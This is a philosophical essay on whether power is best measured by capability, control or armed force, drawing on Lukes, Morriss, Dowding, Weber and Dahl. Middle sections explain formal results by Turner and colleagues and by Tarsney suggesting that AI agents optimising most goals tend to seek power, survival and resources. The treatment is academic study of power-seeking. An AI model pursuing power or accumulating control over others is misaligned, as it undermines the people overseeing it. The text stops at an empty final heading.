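# Capability, control and armed force as measures of ultimate power

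## What it means to call one agent more powerful than another

In philosophy and the social sciences, power is an agent's ability to make a difference to the world or to other agents. John Locke defined it as the ability to make or receive a change, and the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021), in *Power*, adds the ability to resist one. Almost everyone can accept a definition this broad, but people disagree about how to compare the power of different agents. Calling a person, a state or a whole civilization more powerful than another may mean that it can bring about more, that it controls the others, or that it would win in a fight, and an agent that is more powerful in one of these senses is not always more powerful in the others.

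In *Three Notions of “Power”*, John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, uses three people to distinguish some of these meanings. Zhu Di was emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him presents and made a show of submission, and he sent them home with gifts that were often worth more than theirs. Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which Facebook bought in 2012 for $1 billion. The sale presumably made him very rich, but the company had only 13 employees, so he had few people to command. Benjamin Jesty was an English dairy farmer who knew that milkmaids sometimes caught cowpox, a mild disease, and never caught smallpox afterwards. During a smallpox outbreak in 1774, he deliberately gave his wife and children cowpox, some twenty years before Edward Jenner made the technique famous. Louis XV of France, who had a kingdom's wealth and obedience, died of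 smallpox in 1774.

Wentworth calls the emperor's kind of power dominance. If Bob gives way to Alice and Carol gives way to Bob, Carol will usually give way to Alice too, so dominance produces a ranking with someone at the top. Systrom had bargaining power, the ability to get things from others in trade. With enough traders and goods, everything acquires a price and each trader has a budget, so bargaining power also comes close to a single quantity, money. Jesty got what he wanted, which was protection from smallpox. In a perfectly efficient market, being able to do that would add nothing to bargaining power, since anyone with money could pay somebody else to do the job just as well. But in 1774 nobody was selling reliable protection, or if anyone was, buyers could not tell it from the many fakes, so Jesty had to work it out for himself. He could not have turned his discovery into a cure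 for ageing or the proof of a theorem, and Wentworth concludes that getting what one wants has no single scale.

The imperial example does not show that the emperor was unable to get better terms from his visitors. He may have overpaid them because he valued their display of submission and could afford it. The example does show that receiving deference is different from coming out ahead in an exchange, which is enough for the argument. Jesty's case also needs a small correction, because his family might have escaped smallpox without the cowpox. He had the ability to protect them, which Louis XV lacked, whether or not the infection ever reached the farm.

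None of the three notions is armed force, and readers of the essay noticed the omission. One pointed out that Zhu Di took the throne by overthrowing his predecessor, Zhu Yunwen. Another argued that the core of dominance is the credible threat, which also backs law, taxation and defence, and that backing down is only a symptom. One reply was that a monopoly on violence need not create a hierarchy, because a government could enforce property and contracts and leave everything else to trade. Wentworth regards dominance as a crude trick that evolved to spare animals harmful fights, and he expects more capable agents, including future AI, to rely on it less. The discussion did not settle how much obedience rests on violence. That is a factual question, and using one term for both would settle it by definition.

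### Capability, control, armed force and command

Capability is the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not anyone else has to obey. Jesty could protect people against smallpox, though he gave orders to hardly anyone outside his own household.

Control is the ability to determine what other agents do, or what happens in a domain, even against resistance. For example, a charlatan with a fashionable smallpox remedy can determine which medicine half a town takes, even though he lacks the capability to cure anyone and has no soldiers.

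Armed force, the means of physical violence, consists of troops, weapons and the organisation that uses them. A government whose regiments stay in barracks during a coup may be unable to hold its own capital, even though it still officially has all its tanks.

A person has command over force when the people operating the weapons obey them. Command is distinct from the weapons themselves. If a general's loyal army runs out of ammunition, he still has command but no longer has force, and the population around him may ignore him.

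Control is itself a capability, that of moving other people, and command over force is control over a small and unusual group of them. Lukes uses Spinoza's terms to treat *potestas*, power over somebody else, as a variety of *potentia*, the power of anything to exist and act. The political scientist Keith Dowding similarly told Zan Boag, in an interview for *New Philosopher*, that power over others is a subset of power to do things, because one way to get certain things is to get other people to do them. The charlatan therefore has some capability even though he cannot heal, and a ranking of agents by what they can bring about may put him low while a ranking by control puts him high.

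Morriss argues in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that the concept of power is the concept of an ability. People depend on one another for nearly everything they can do, which might seem to erase the distinction between power to do something and power over someone. Morriss accepts that this interdependence is an important fact about the world but denies that it is part of the concept of power.

### Why winning is not power, and neither are weapons

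An ability can go unused for years, so it is easy to mistake for something more visible. The political theorist Peter Morriss, whose book *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* first appeared in 1987, warned against two such mistakes and wrote the entries on both for Dowding's *Encyclopedia of Power* (Morriss 2011). The exercise fallacy confuses power with its successful use, and the vehicle fallacy confuses power with the resources that produce it. Lukes traces both to the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who thought Hume reduced powers to their exercise and Descartes reduced the powers of bodies to their geometry.

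Lukes argues that political scientists who equated power with winning contested decisions committed the exercise fallacy. People often win without having done anything to bring the victory about. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out Brian Barry's argument, which defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. If a legislator's side would win 70 per cent of votes if she stayed at home and 72 per cent if she turned up, nearly all of her success is luck. For Barry, power grows with the amount of opposition an actor can overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to lie closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

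Dowding extends this to whole groups. British farmers after the Second World War made up about 2 per cent of voters, yet governments of both parties often did what they wanted, because farming mattered strategically and the farmers' interest coincided with the government's. He calls this systematic luck. Lukes and Haglund object, using his parallel case of capitalists, that when outcomes match one group's interests year after year, unequal power probably sustains the match. They argue that politicians know how investors will react and act accordingly, without any investor having to contact them. Dowding's test is to challenge the group's interests and see whether it can respond, which a merely lucky group cannot do. That seems the right test, but it is awkward to run because the groups in question are, by assumption, the ones that nobody challenges.

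The standard example of the vehicle fallacy is a bottle of whisky. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) explains that the bottle on the shelf has the capacity to make someone drunk, but only if someone drinks it, and how drunk depends on the drinker's weight, habits and company. Money, diplomats and guns are similar. They are power resources, which can produce power in the right circumstances, but an inventory of them leaves those circumstances out.

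Lukes and Kitchen draw opposite lessons from the Vietnam War. Lukes cites it, along with postwar Iraq, to show that military superiority is not the same as power. Kitchen cites it to show that failure is not the same as weakness, since few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although it did not achieve its aims. Both can be right if we specify what the power was a power to do. The United States could destroy far more than its opponent could, but could not make it give up. Kitchen also denies that the outcome shows the United States to have been less powerful even within that particular relationship, which is harder to accept. A single failed attempt is compatible with a good chance of success, but years of failure with large forces committed are evidence that the chance was poor. Lukes's view is safer here. He holds that the exercise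 of power is evidence of it and that a count of resources is a clue to where it lies, but that power is identical with neither.

Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, thinks Morriss conceded too little to people who measure power by counting resources. He argues that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally, against what others hold. The power of money, for example, depends on its distribution. A bidder with a thousand pounds can outbid rivals who have a hundred each but not rivals who have ten thousand. Because what a resource can do depends on the other players, Dowding concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power. He also counts more than weapons and money as resources. In the interview with Boag, he lists four taken from the game theorist John Harsanyi: information, authority, conditional incentives (threats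 and offers) and unconditional incentives, such as a tax on salt. He adds reputation, which may lead a school bully to stop bothering a boy who never gives way, even though the boy is no stronger than before.

The reply answers the crude version of the fallacy. It explains why an army's size is a poor measure of power until it is compared with the opposing army's. Political scientists already make such comparisons with the capability ratio, one state's share of the combined material resources of two disputing states. But relative measurement does not explain the outcome in Vietnam, where the American share was overwhelming. To explain it, Dowding would have to count North Vietnamese stubbornness as a resource, as he counts the schoolboy's, and he is entitled to. However, a list that can be extended to include whatever explained the last upset will fit every result afterwards without predicting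 any. So resources can measure power where one can identify and weigh them before the contest. Whether troops and weapons meet that condition is an empirical matter.

### Three positions on ultimate power

Lukes says it is relatively straightforward to ask whether an agent can bring about a particular outcome. Assessing overall power is harder, because someone has to decide which outcomes count and how much. A judge's power to pass a death sentence, for example, counts for far more than the power everyone has to move the air by speaking. The assessment also depends on the circumstances. Morriss distinguishes ableness, which is what an agent can do as things actually stand, from ability, which is what it can do across a range of conditions. Claims about ultimate power are nearly always about ability, because they concern what would happen if the others resisted with everything they had.

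On the capability view, the most powerful agent is the one that can bring about the most, whether or not anyone submits to it. On the control view, which runs from Max Weber to Robert Dahl, it is the agent that can make its will prevail over the others. Those who treat armed force as the ultimate power can accept that knowledge, money and office are real powers, but they claim that the holders keep them only as long as whoever would win an armed conflict lets them. Kitchen reports a version of this claim as an axiom of realism, the school of international relations that treats war as the last resort that decides all else. He rejects it, arguing that superior military power is not generally decisive in war or in peacetime competition. Menge's more sceptical *The role of power in social explanation* argues that attempts to ground power in the ability to use force, in resources and in collective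 acceptance all fail to identify a stable causal capacity, one that works the same way whatever the social conditions. If that is right, no general theory of power can explain social life, though we can still ask who is most powerful in a given setting.

The capability, control and armed-force views of power differ on prediction, obedience, collective agency and ranking. If armed force is the measure of ultimate power, the better-armed side should usually prevail, which can be tested against the record of wars and disputes. If that prediction failed, it would not count against the other two views.

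Obedience is a particular problem for the armed-force position, because weapons need people to operate them. If soldiers can refuse orders, ultimate power belongs to whoever they obey, and it starts to look like a kind of control.

A civilization may not be an agent. It is a natural candidate for the most capable thing there is, because its members together can do things that no ruler or army could do alone. But Lukes ascribes power to a collective only where its members have no co-ordination problem, or can overcome it, so that the collective can act. On this view, a civilization that never decides anything would have no power of its own, however much its members can do.

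People can be ranked by dominance or wealth, but there is no common scale for comparing Jesty's kind of power, as a vaccinator, with a mathematician's. If overall power is like that, two agents may each be able to do something the other cannot, without either being more powerful or the two being equally powerful. There may then be no most powerful agent.

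## The case for defining power by capability

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defined a person's power as the "present means to obtain some future apparent good". The good can be anything the person wants, whether or not it is worth having. Some of the means are natural, such as unusual strength, prudence or eloquence. Others are instrumental, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire through their natural powers or by luck and then use to acquire more. Hobbes thought the greatest human power came from many people uniting, but his definition does not require anyone to obey. A hermit with the strength and tools to grow food has power under this definition.

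Nearly three centuries later, Bertrand Russell's *Power* (1938) defined power as "the production of intended effects". The word "intended" matters because people have many effects that are weak evidence of their power. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* gives the example of someone who accidentally falls into a pond. The person's body displaces water, but the person exercises no more power as an agent than water does when it dissolves sugar.

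Read literally, Hobbes's definition commits the vehicle fallacy because it equates power with means, which are resources, and Russell's commits the exercise fallacy because it implies that someone who has not yet done anything has no power. Morriss's own account avoids both by defining power as an ability. This definition also fits the history of the word "power", which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin traced to French and Latin verbs meaning "to be able".

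Gilabert defines an agent's power with respect to an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The definition covers power over things, other people and oneself, so a person with more self-discipline is in that respect more powerful. It also allows for degrees. For example, two players may both be able to win a game, but one may be more likely to win if both try.

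Capability in this sense includes physical force. Gilabert disagrees with the philosopher Rainer Forst, who holds that power works by shaping the reasons on which other people act. For Forst, a dictator who threatens a dissident exercises power, but a dictator who shoots one merely treats the dissident as a physical object, which suggests that power has broken down. Gilabert replies that a threat of prison works only on someone who believes it can be carried out, and that the ability to carry it out is already a power. A convincing bluff works too, so this does not prove that control always rests on a real capability. Still, the ability to imprison people seems to be a power even when nobody has been threatened with it.

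### An agent alone in a universe

The main argument for the capability view is a thought experiment about a universe that contains one agent and no other minds. The agent can cure any disease it catches, build whatever it can design and move planets into new orbits. It has nobody to command, persuade or fight. Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. This agent has no social relationships, so by Weber's definition it has no power, which seems wrong. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (2013) quotes Pitkin making the same point about ordinary people. She writes that one person's power over another is relational, but the power to accomplish something by oneself "is not relational at all".

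The case becomes stronger if we add a second universe whose only inhabitant can barely lift a stone. Neither agent controls anybody, so a ranking by control over others cannot separate them, although one can move planets. If we instead give the planet-mover a single helpless, obedient companion, its control over others goes from none to complete, but it can bring about hardly anything that it could not before.

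The thought experiment of the solitary agent counts only against the narrower claim that power is always power over other agents. Power could still be control in the broader sense of determining what happens in a domain, since the solitary agent determines what happens in its whole universe. But control of this kind is hard to distinguish from capability when there is nobody to resist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), however, Pitkin herself thought that power to do things and power over people were fundamentally different concepts, and that it was a mistake to combine them in one account. If so, the solitary agent has power to do things, but we can't infer from this who has power over people. Lukes had a related worry in 1974, when he rejected definitions based on capacity because they obscure the fact that people exercise power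 over other people. He later came to treat power as a capacity himself. Hannah Arendt also defined power as an ability, but she meant the ability to act in concert, which vanishes when people disperse, so on her account the solitary agent would have no power.

The thought experiment shows that an agent can be very powerful, in at least one ordinary sense, without controlling anybody, but it does not establish that capability is the right basis for comparison once there are other agents. Making that case requires a way to compare agents that can do different things.

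### Averaging over many goals

One option is to measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a measure of this kind, called POWER. The paper examines whether AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn from numerical rewards, would tend to seek power whatever their objectives.

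Their model is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away counts at γ^t of its value, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. Let V(R, s) be the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent can expect if it starts in state s. Then:

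POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(R, s) − R(s)] over a distribution D of reward functions

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent had no control over starting in state s. An agent that got a reward of 1 at every later step would collect γ/(1 − γ) in total, so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A dead end, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there, POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers. If the agent can visit the second state but has to come straight back each time, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and falls towards 0.58 as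 γ approaches 1. An agent that can reach any of nine states in one step, and stay there, has a POWER of 0.9, the maximum in a nine-state world.

The dead end scores 1/2 even though an agent there cannot do anything, because the measure includes rewards that would arrive anyway, which Barry would call luck. Differences in POWER are therefore safer to use than its level, and Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative, comparing one action with another. They also prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, a move it can easily reverse makes almost no difference to its power.

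A more serious difficulty is the choice of D. If the only goal in D is to be in the dead end, then the dead end has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by proving a result about most distributions. Suppose the useful options in one state include a copy of those in another, once we swap some of the labels on the states. Any distribution of goals has variants, which we produce by changing which states get which rewards. At least as many of these variants give more POWER to the state with more options as give it less.

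They prove similar results about behaviour. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with "game over", while a player who survives still has thousands of possible futures. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid the ghost, although most of those functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

"Most" here gives every variant the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice. The result also compares only two states at a time. Most variants may rank state 1 above state 2, and most may rank state 2 above state 3, without most of them ranking all three in that order. The theorem supports the intuition that having more options means having more power, but anyone who wants a single number still has to say which goals count and how much.

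### Comparing what agents can attain

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) tries to avoid choosing a distribution. He represents a situation by the set of lotteries that an agent in it can attain. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance of recovering from an illness and a 30 per cent chance of dying. The agent can attain a lottery if some strategy would produce it. Because the agent can also mix strategies at random, every mixture of two attainable lotteries is attainable.

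L(A) is the set of lotteries an agent can attain in situation A. The agent has more power in A than in B if L(A) is, in some sense, wider than L(B). Tarsney considers four senses of "wider", two of which use a permutation π that relabels the outcomes and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| Relation | A gives more power than B if | An agent with unknown goals, choosing between A and B |
|---|---|---|
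| Inclusion | L(B) ⊂ L(A): A offers everything that B offers, and more | is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| Interiority | L(B) lies inside L(A) without touching its boundary | chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | π(L(B)) ⊂ L(A) for some relabelling π | is at least as likely to choose A as B, but not always more likely |
| Permuted interiority | π(L(B)) lies inside L(A), for some π, without touching its boundary | is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

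The last column lists the results Tarsney proves. His agents maximise expected utility, so they assign a value to each outcome and choose the lottery with the highest average value. To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, he draws these values from a probability distribution that has no bias towards any outcome, rules out no set of values of any size, and gives zero probability to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. Many distributions meet these conditions, and his results hold for all of them.

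If situation A includes every lottery available in B, the agent can still choose in A whatever it would have chosen in B, so A is never worse. For some goals the additional lotteries in A are better, and for the others the agent is indifferent between A and B. The agent is therefore more likely to choose A overall.

Interiority rules out this indifference. If the best lottery in B lies strictly inside L(A), then in A the agent can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can therefore do better in A than in B.

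Permuted inclusion is meant to capture the idea that the amount of power someone has should not depend on which outcomes they can bring about. Tarsney gives an example to show that it does not guarantee a preference for the wider set. In situation B, the agent gets outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/6. In situation A, it can choose between two lotteries. One gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other gives them 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in B, A contains B's lottery and one more. But anyone who prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will choose B, and anyone with the opposite preference will choose A. Since the two preferences are equally likely, the extra option in A does not make A more likely to be chosen. Permuted interiority avoids the problem by requiring the wider set to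 extend beyond the relabelled set on every side.

Several familiar kinds of advantage fit these definitions. An agent that dies can attain only one lottery, the one that results without it, and it could usually have attained the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Survival therefore gives at least as much power as death, and normally more. Free information cannot reduce what an agent can attain, because the agent can always ignore it. Money and energy come close to satisfying interiority to the extent that they help with every goal, which explains why Hobbes put riches on his list. But Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority are very demanding. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the two relations will rarely rank the alternatives.

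### When neither agent can do everything the other can

Tarsney's definitions concern situations that a single agent might enter, but we can also use them to compare what two agents can attain. Suppose X can secure one goal with probability 0.9 and two other goals with probability 0.1 each, depending on which it pursues. Y can secure any of the three with probability 0.5. X is better at the first goal and Y is better at the others, so neither can match the other on every goal. Relabelling the goals does not change this, because X has one chance that is higher than any of Y's and two that are lower.

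We can get a single score for each agent by giving each goal a weight and averaging the probabilities. The weight might represent the importance of the goal, or the probability that an agent would have that goal and no other. In the second case, the score is the same kind of average as POWER.

| Weights on the three goals | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
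| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Y is well ahead when the three goals have equal weights, and X is well ahead when the first goal has most of the weight. They tie when the first goal has a weight of 0.5, however we divide the rest between the other two. The abilities of X and Y don't change from row to row, so the change in the ranking comes entirely from the weights.

Russell had noticed the problem in 1938. He thought that if two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person clearly has more power. This is close to Tarsney's inclusion, except that Russell compared what people achieve and Tarsney compares what they could achieve. But suppose two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one achieves only the first and the other only the second. Russell saw no way to estimate which of them had more power. He did allow that,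 roughly, someone who achieves many intended effects is more powerful than someone who achieves few. That works for large differences, but it requires counting effects, and it is not obvious whether an artist who paints twelve good pictures has achieved one thing or twelve.

Tarsney proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. A veto lets it rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others at 1/12. An easily pleased agent, which regards nine outcomes as perfect and one as worthless, prefers the veto because it guarantees a perfect outcome, while the boost gives only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that is hard to please, and values only one outcome, prefers the boost because it gives that outcome a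 probability of 1/4 instead of 1/9.

If we know only that an agent's goals show no bias between outcomes, we cannot say whether hard-to-please or easy-to-please agents are more common. Ranking the veto above the boost is wrong if most agents are hard to please, and the opposite ranking is wrong if most are easy to please. Treating the two as equal fails for the same reason. Tarsney concludes that no ranking of every pair of situations can guarantee that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the situation ranked as having more power.

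A complete measure is still possible, and Tarsney describes one. For every possible set of outcomes, it finds the highest probability the agent could give to the outcome falling in that set, then averages these probabilities. With ten outcomes, the boost scores about 0.58 and the veto about 0.56, but a population that is easy to please would still choose the veto. Someone might reasonably adopt the measure anyway, because a measure of power does not have to predict what people will choose. They would then need another reason to count outcomes this way, and producing a number for every case is a weak one.

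The capability view does better when one agent is far ahead of the rest. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1, which is close to omnipotence. Absolute power ranks above every other situation on inclusion and permuted inclusion, and above every situation in which the agent cannot guarantee any set of outcomes on the two versions of interiority. No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but the value of a situation changes gradually as the attainable lotteries change. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is therefore almost as good, whatever the agent wants.

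In the example, an agent Z that could secure each of the three goals with probability 0.99 would beat both X and Y on every possible weighting. We could call Z the most powerful of the three without deciding whether X is more powerful than Y. Tarsney draws a similar distinction about AI. If future systems have a good chance of getting near-absolute power, they would find it tempting under most possible goals, unless it required a large sacrifice or the alternative was already very good. If they have to live among many other agents of comparable power, as people do now, knowing that power is useful may not help us much in predicting what they will do.

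### Whether it is trivial that power is useful

A common complaint about these definitions is that they make power useful by definition. Tarsney quotes a version from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who says that if power means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then of course it is useful, but we learn nothing about the world from this.

Tarsney points out that Gallow's definition depends on a particular agent's ends, while inclusion and interiority do not refer to anyone's ends. He agrees that his results for these two relations are elementary, but thinks they are still interesting. They imply, for example, that agents will take risks to get more power. Suppose an agent with only one goal can either accept a situation that gives it a 50 per cent chance of success, or risk losing everything to reach one that gives it a 60 per cent chance. The gamble is worth taking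 if the risk is below one in six. If the better situation is better in the sense of interiority, there is some level of risk that any agent with preferences would accept. The results also explain why survival, information and money are useful for so many purposes, whereas earlier writers had tended to list them separately.

The reply seems right, and the negative results also support it. If power were useful simply by definition, permuted inclusion would not have failed, and the veto and the boost would have been easy to rank. In any case, the fact that power turns out to be worth having is a weak objection to a definition of it.

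The objection does count against the further inference that, because having more options is useful for most goals, controlling other people is too. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents acting optimally over long periods would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they also say that they do not yet understand formally whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers anybody else. Tarsney also leaves the question open. So these theorems are evidence that capability is useful, but only indirect evidence that agents will want to dominate one another.

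### Depending on what others will allow

Nobody could get in the solitary agent's way, but in a populated world, what people can do depends on how others respond. Dowding made this point about money, and he gives another example in a note to *Power, Capability and Ableness*. Studies of American state supreme courts found that decisions go with the first voters more often when judges vote in order of seniority than when they vote in reverse or random order. Moving a judge to the front of the order may make her more able to bring about the verdict she wants, even though her legal skill stays the same.

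Tarsney describes a more extreme case in which a group of people are ordering a pizza together. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if anyone suggested something else, the others would go along. Each person can therefore bring about any possible order with certainty, so on Tarsney's definition they all have absolute power over the pizza at once, though it would be odd to call any of them a dictator.

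Morriss's distinction between ableness and ability helps here. As things stand, each diner is able to get any pizza, but that would change if someone else had a strong opinion. If three diners insisted on three different pizzas and drew lots, each would have a one in three chance of success. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler, whom Dowding discusses, separate ableness from ability by locating power in the rules of the game, before considering anyone's preferences. On this approach, whether the other diners happen to be agreeable is a matter of luck.

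We could go further and count only what an agent can guarantee no matter what everyone else does. This would deal with the pizza example, but it would also make nearly everyone powerless. A prime minister cannot guarantee anything if every official refuses to work, and an ordinary person cannot guarantee even a telephone conversation, since the other person may not answer. A useful measure of capability has to assume some resistance but not total resistance, and the definition alone does not specify how much.

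Resistance can change the ranking. In the example, we could not rank X against Y without weighting the goals, because X had a 0.9 chance of securing the first one. Suppose Y could cut this chance to 0.2 by opposing X, and X could not hinder Y. In a conflict, Y would then be ahead on all three goals, so we could call it more powerful without using weights. We would still be comparing what each agent can bring about, but the answer would depend on which could get its way against the other, the ability that matters most on the control view.

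## The case for defining power by control

Weber defined power as the probability of getting one's way despite resistance. This excludes an agent alone in a universe, because he was writing about societies, where people have wills of their own. Nobody has to actually resist for someone to have power. A landlord whose tenants always pay on time still has power over them if he could collect the rent from tenants who refused. The means could be the courts, hired thugs or shaming them in church, because Weber let the probability rest on anything. He thought this made the concept amorphous, since almost any quality might sometimes help someone impose their will. He therefore preferred a narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, usually translated as "domination" or "authority". It is the probability that particular people will obey a command with a particular content.

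In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl put the idea in a form researchers could try to measure. He proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Let p₁ be the probability that B does it if A intervenes, and p₂ the probability if A does not. A's power over B in this matter is p₁ − p₂. If a student has a 50 per cent chance of reading a book unprompted, and 90 per cent once the teacher threatens to fail anyone who has not read it, the teacher's power is 0.4. Dahl imagined a man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right. He has no power over them, because they would do so anyway, whereas a policeman who diverts them from their usual route has a great deal.

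However, people can affect someone's behaviour without controlling it. Battegazzorre, in *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017), quotes the sociologist Dennis Wrong's example of a man with paranoid delusions who refuses to leave his house because he fears that his neighbours will attack him. Wrong denied that the neighbours have power over him. Battegazzorre concludes that in a true power relation, the person subject to power must be able to predict realistically what the power-holder will do. This seems too strict, because a successful bluffer controls people whose predictions are wrong. The neighbours lack control because they have not chosen to keep the man indoors, and may not know that he is afraid of them. Gilabert's definition of power would require them to determine voluntarily whether he goes out.

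In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes argued that an account like Dahl's misses the most effective kind of control, which is shaping what people want so that there is no resistance to overcome. Suppose a ruler and his priests have raised their subjects to regard tribute as a sacred duty. The subjects will pay whether or not he demands it, so p₁ and p₂ are both close to 1 and his power by Dahl's measure is close to zero. To find the ruler's power, we have to ask instead whether the subjects would have wanted to pay if nobody had taught them to. That is much harder to establish, because we can't observe what the same people would have wanted after a different upbringing.

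Lukes originally also required that the control go against the interests of the person under it. He dropped this requirement in the second edition, in 2005, where he accepted that some power over people benefits them or at least does them no harm. The change matters for ranking agents because, under his original definition, an agent that controlled everyone for their own good would have no power.

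People's wants and options can also be restricted without anyone intending it. In *Nobody to shoot*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) disagree about cases where people seem to be subject to power but no identifiable actor is responsible for their situation. Hayward would still call this power and domination, but Lukes thinks only agents can have power or dominate. Lukes's restriction is the natural one for comparing agents, since a custom or a market may bind people tightly but is not a candidate for the most powerful agent.

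### Capabilities that rivals can block

The main argument for the control view is that, among rivals, a capability counts only if the others cannot block it, so to find the most powerful agent we should ask who can stop whom. The argument generalises from cases like that of two towns, one of which has engineers who can build mills, canals and waterworks. The other has no engineers, but it holds the only pass through which the first can bring in iron, and it can close the pass at will. The first town has no similar hold over the second. The first could do far more if left alone, but it can build only what the second allows, so the control view counts the second as more powerful.

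Suppose an agent would succeed at a task with probability c if nobody interfered, and its rivals could stop it with probability b if they tried. If they try, it succeeds with probability c(1 − b). An agent with c = 0.9 whose rivals can stop it three times out of four will succeed 22.5 per cent of the time. An agent with c = 0.3 that nobody can stop will succeed 30 per cent of the time, although it is only a third as likely to succeed when unopposed.

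The same formula limits the argument. If c is zero, freedom from interference is worth nothing, and the lower town cannot get itself a canal by closing the pass. The argument therefore shows that capability is a poor measure of power among rivals if we ignore their ability to interfere, but not that control by itself would be a good measure.

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2021) argues that people who reduce all social power to power over others have confused power over others with power despite resistance. He takes social power to be a relation between an agent and outcomes. A smuggler who gets brandy past customs officers has power despite their resistance, but she does not have power over them, because she does not determine what they do and they go on searching carts. A doctor whose patients trust her has power over them because they do what she tells them, though she might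 be helpless if they resisted. To keep a capability among rivals, an agent needs power despite their resistance but does not strictly need power over them, so the argument supports defining power by the first kind of control.

A defender of the control view could reply that commanding the customs officers is much better than outwitting them. The smuggler has to succeed again on every trip, and the officers may learn her methods, whereas a minister who can call them off deals with every trip at once. This gives ambitious agents a good reason to seek control over their rivals, and gives us a good reason to expect the most capable agent in a crowded world to have a lot of it. But the reply is about what tends to keep power safe, rather than what power is. A trader on an island that no customs officer can reach would be just as safe without commanding anybody.

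### One concept of social power or two

In *Power to and power over* (2012), Pamela Pansardi makes a stronger claim than the blocking argument. She argues that "power to" and "power over" describe the same social facts and are two aspects of a single concept of social power. Theorists usually treat "power over" as a relation between people and "power to" as a disposition of one person, but she holds that "power to" also refers to social relations.

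One of Pansardi's arguments starts from an account of power that Dowding developed from Barry's. On this account, a person's power is the probability that they get what they want, if they act, across all the possible situations that differ from the actual one only in what everybody else prefers. Suppose a woman wants to build a house on her own land. Whether she has the power to build it depends on what would happen if the neighbours, the council and the bricklayers preferred her not to. If she could still build, she can override their preferences; otherwise she has just been lucky that they were content. Dowding distinguishes outcome power, the ability to bring things about, from social power, the ability to do so by changing other people's incentives. Pansardi concludes that anyone who has outcome power already has social power.

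The argument fails only at its last step. Testing someone's power involves imagining that other people object. But the woman might get her house by laying the bricks herself, at night, behind a tall hedge. Like the smuggler, she would override the others' preferences without changing their incentives or behaviour. So outcome power has to survive opposition to count for much, but it need not involve influencing the opponents.

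In his reply to Pansardi, Morriss asked for a narrower account of "power over" and a richer vocabulary for what people do to one another. He denied that our dependence on others is part of the concept of power. They also disagreed about his distinction between ability and ableness. Pansardi wanted to drop the word "ableness" because she defined power itself as being able to do something as things actually stand. Morriss answered that she had not shown the distinction to be redundant. Battegazzorre considers the exchange inconclusive and proposes an intermediate position. He notes that Morriss's concept of "power to" is broad enough to include every case of "power over", so the two sides are arguing about the remaining cases, in which somebody does something without apparently having power over anyone.

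If a landowner closes a path in the hills, a walker can no longer take her walk because her relations with someone else have changed. If she breaks a leg, she also cannot take her walk, but nobody has stopped her or gained any power over her. Morriss can describe both as losses of power. Pansardi could fairly reply that she is defining social power, so the broken leg is outside her subject. But then we cannot use her thesis to determine which agent is the most powerful overall, because agents differ in what they can do to the world as well as in their relations with each other.

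### Power over all things

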